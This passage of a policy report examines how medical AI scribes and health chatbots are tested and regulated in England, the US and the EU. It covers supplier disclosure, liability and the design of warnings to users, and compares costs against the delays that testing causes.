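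English guidance already contains much of this plan. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer and write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the product is safe enough for its use. They should also ask the supplier for evidence on the product's rate of errors and omissions, including tests with clinicians. A user must approve each output before anyone acts on it. The organisation must continue to audit the notes, and collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

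The guidance also covers problems that a test on clear recordings would miss. Scribes may do worse with some accents, people who speak English as a second language, and patients with speech disorders. If a patient mentions a possible diagnosis, the scribe may record it as confirmed. Pilots can last up to four months, and suppliers must still meet the other requirements during a pilot.

However, the guidance omits several items on the practices' list. It does not ask for repeated runs or live demonstrations, and it sets no limit on errors. Organisations have to define their own measures of accuracy. The guidance suggests that the system be available 99.9% of the time, but a scribe could meet that target and still write the wrong drug in one out of every ten notes.

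No central body fills these gaps either. NHS England keeps a list of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England only checks that their paperwork is complete. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* states that the local organisation is responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A hospital with a strong technical team may test a scribe thoroughly, while a small practice will probably have to trust the supplier's documents.

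A scribe faces stricter checks if it counts as a medical device. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains how the British medicines and devices regulator decides which scribes count. A scribe that transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, and adds no suggestions, is not a medical device. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. An outside body has to certify devices above the lowest risk class.

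British law decides whether software is a medical device by its maker's stated purpose, so two identical products can be classified differently. In one of the MHRA's examples, an AI scribe only summarises conversations, but it counts as a medical device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The same software with more modest advertising would not count as one. The rule is clear and hard to evade with a disclaimer, but a wrong drug in a patient's record is equally dangerous whether or not the scribe is classified as a medical device.

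The exemption also relies heavily on the clinician's review. NHS England lists automation bias among the risks, yet it does not ask organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Scribes outside the device rules must still meet the NHS's own safety standard for digital products, but they avoid the external certification that would be most likely to reveal a weak review.

NHS England's joint letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), tells boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance, audit the supplier and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". A practice that signs the supplier's standard contract may have none of these rights and may learn of an update only when the generated notes begin to look different.

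### American and European rules

According to MedTech Dive, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised over 1,500 medical devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, which includes LLMs. In August it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might assess generative AI devices. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

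The paper starts from a problem that also limits any test of a chatbot. Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to an FDA passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The agency therefore looks to how doctors qualify, through exams, supervised practice and later re-evaluation.

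*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a process in which a product would first be benchmarked on clinical knowledge and safety, then tested under more realistic conditions. These later tests might use real past patient data, actors playing patients, or *shadow deployment*, in which the software processes current cases but nobody acts on its output. The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. After launch, the maker might repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples.

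This covers much of what the practices list, but Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how makers should set the criteria a product must meet. The paper also leaves the number of test cases open. Without either, "clinical confirmation" could mean testing on 30 easy cases or 3,000 difficult ones. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper leaves unclear which products count as devices.

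American buyers may wait a long time for FDA policy on generative AI in medical devices. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency's consultation closed in October with hundreds of comments. Covington, a law firm, thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA issued a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later.

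The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on makers and users of *high-risk* systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and a suitable level of accuracy. These are the EU rules that matter most here, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed their deadlines. National Law Review lists medical devices among the products affected and warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how to comply.

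| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NHS England's guidance on scribes, version 3 | Current since 29 July 2026 |
| MHRA's guidance on which scribes are medical devices | Current since 29 July 2026 |
| FDA's discussion paper on generative AI | Comments closed on 19 October 2026; no policy yet |
| EU duties to tell people about AI use | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| EU high-risk duties, stand-alone systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
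| EU high-risk duties, AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |

European law already requires organisations that use AI to support their staff's *AI literacy*, or understanding of such systems. This requirement is sensible but provides weak protection on its own. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

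### What buyers need to know

Few practices can spend 250 hours on a test, so most depend on what the supplier tells them. The useful answers in the next table are invented, but a supplier that had tested its product properly could give similar ones.

| The buyer's question | An answer that helps little | An answer that helps |
|---|---|---|
| What did you test? | "Clinically validated" | Version 4.2, on 300 recorded consultations in English, five notes from each |
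| How does it fail? | "AI can make mistakes" | It sometimes drops the word "not" when two people speak at once, and it often leaves out social problems |
| How often does it fail? | "98% accurate" | 2 severe, 31 moderate and 240 minor errors in 1,500 notes |
| What happens when you change it? | "We are always improving" | 30 days' notice, new test results, and the option to delay the update |

The second row may be the most valuable. A doctor who knows that the scribe drops "not" can look for that error, and a practice can avoid using the scribe in consultations about social problems. The number of recordings matters too, since 1,500 notes from 300 consultations are weaker evidence than 1,500 notes, one from each of 1,500 consultations.

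The companies behind the models publish *system cards*, much longer successors to GPT-2's model card, which describe tests of what a model can do and how it could cause harm. These help a supplier choose a model, but a practice can't learn from them how often a scribe gets drugs wrong, because the supplier adds speech recognition, instructions, templates and a link to the record system. In its discussion paper, the FDA likewise makes the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device as a whole.

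Model cards from outside the largest companies are often incomplete. Research cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 17.4% of model cards on Hugging Face had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations.

A supplier may lack the information a buyer needs. Many scribes run on another company's model, and that company can change it. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications. Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that this resembles an arrangement for drugs where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the regulator what is in it without telling the drug company. The regulator would learn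 more about the model, but a hospital that buys the product would not.

NHS England's list of suppliers is more open to buyers because it includes supporting documents. Suppliers must show evidence of real benefit in an NHS setting and describe how they monitor performance. But a supplier can describe in detail how it counts errors without reporting the number.

Good disclosure matters more because responsibility often falls on the people with the least information. The letter to NHS leaders makes users responsible for validating whatever a scribe generates. NHS England warns that liability may fall on the hospital or practice if the supplier does not accept it, and that there is little case law. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that US groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying the FDA to hold developers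 responsible, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products.

Their argument is strong for hidden faults. A doctor cannot know that last week's update made the scribe worse at recognizing drug names. The argument is weaker for an obvious error in a note that the doctor signed without reading. Responsibility could be divided according to what each side can know, with the supplier answering for failure rates and unannounced changes, and the doctor for any check that was possible in the time available. Both sides would need the supplier's test results for this to work.

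### What users are told

Patients and other non-experts can't use a table of error rates as a buyer can, and most receive much less information. The EU's transparency duties, which apply from 2 August 2026 according to the law firm Cobalt, include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. It is reasonable to want to know this, but knowing it does not protect anyone from a wrong answer. In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, people readily agreed with the LLM even though nearly all recognised it as an AI.

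Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, a clinic that sends patients clinical information written by generative AI must say so in the message and explain how to reach a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has reviewed the message, so this law, too, relies on the quality of the review.

Chatbots mostly rely on one general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller message works better. They recruited 540 American adults online, randomly assigned them to five groups, and analyzed results from the 500 who passed an attention check. One group saw only the usual warning, at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first read cards about the risks of LLMs, each with an example of a poor answer and an explanation of what was wrong. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health,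 and two of the four groups also read why LLMs make such errors.

Everyone then looked at the same five conversations, on diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with answers ChatGPT had written in January 2026. Finally, the participants rated their trust in LLMs for health information and how confident they were about deciding when to use one.

| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Usual sentence | Risk cards |
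|---|---|---|
| Trust in LLMs for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use an LLM | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust, and the health cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining the causes of the errors made no clear difference. Confidence fell only slightly, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

The cards' effects varied by person and task. Participants who knew less about AI started out more trusting, and their trust fell further. Those who knew more felt more confident about their decisions after reading the cards than similar people who had seen only the usual sentence. For medical questions and help living with a condition, the cards shifted preferences from LLMs towards ordinary search. For company when lonely, people preferred the LLM whichever message they had seen.

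The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone would have caught an error. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted LLMs too much, and more confidence would help only if their decisions were good. The participants also gave their ratings soon after reading cards about failures, so some drop in trust is unsurprising, and nobody knows whether it would last a month.

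A more basic weakness of a general warning is that it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 5 of them seriously wrong, and the same warning appears under each. An answer with the warning still has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong. If the warning makes users more cautious and they discard a fifth of the answers at random, they avoid, on average, one wrong answer and lose 19 good ones.

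Now suppose the warning appears under only 14 answers, 4 of them wrong and 10 right. An answer with the warning has a 29% chance of being wrong, and an answer without it has about a 1% chance. Users know which answers to check with a pharmacist. People learn to ignore any sentence that appears every time, but this warning is rare enough that they keep noticing it.

It is hard to decide which answers need a warning. Developers can't rely on a model's stated confidence alone, because models are still poor at identifying their own wrong answers, and the LLM judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested were poor at finding omissions. But they can use what they know about particular risks. A question about drug doses, pregnancy or a small child could always trigger a warning, even if the answer is probably right.

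The message could also state the answer's assumptions. The woman asking about her 78-year-old mother could be told, "This assumes that your kidneys work normally. If you aren't sure, ask a pharmacist before you take it." She would then know which detail matters and what to do next. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers, which found that fear-based messages worked better when they also explained how to respond to the danger. The cards in their own experiment described risks and causes, and did not raise people's confidence. Advice on what to do might have raised it.

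Even a good warning should be the last safeguard added. The MHRA calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction" and expects makers to change the design first and then add other protections. The maker of an AI scribe would do better to show the words from the recording next to each drug and wait for the doctor to confirm them than to print "check all medicines" on every note.

### Cost, delay and access

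The strongest objection to a long list of requirements concerns time more than money. Suppose the 40 practices have 200 doctors, and the scribe saves each of them 16 minutes a day, as in the comparison at five American health systems. Together they would save 267 hours in a five-day week, so they would recover the 250 hours of testing within a week. But if the test delayed the launch by three months, the practices would lose nearly 3,500 hours of doctors' time. Doctors who are close to burnout would also wait three months longer for some relief.

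This justifies testing quickly but not skipping the test. Twenty doctors could start early, with clinicians auditing many of their notes, while the others wait for the results. If every practice in a country ran its own test, most would repeat what others had done, and the smallest would do it badly. One public body could instead run the recordings through every scribe on the market and publish the errors by severity. Each practice would then need only a short local check of its own equipment, patients and record system.

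The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, raises the same concern about regulation in general. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools, discourage investment and hand American leadership to competitors. The Chamber speaks for companies that would bear the costs, but it also says the framework could err in either direction, supports matching evidence to risk, and wants patient safety to be central. An AI scribe that drafts notes for review should not have to pass the same tests as software that changes a dose by itself.

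Regulators could reduce delay by requiring less evidence before launch and more afterwards, and the FDA has asked whether it should do this. Lenz observes that the agency has offered something similar before but has been reluctant to follow through. The approach makes sense when errors are easy to detect and undo. It works badly for omissions, which monitoring tends to miss, and for irreversible harm. It also depends on somebody doing the monitoring. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

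Heavy rules for some products can also push companies towards products the rules do not cover. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", because companies stick to administrative tools until the agency clarifies what it wants. General chatbots are outside the FDA's reach, although millions of people ask them about their health. If testing makes a specialised health chatbot too expensive to launch, people without a doctor will instead ask a general chatbot that no regulator has tested for this use.
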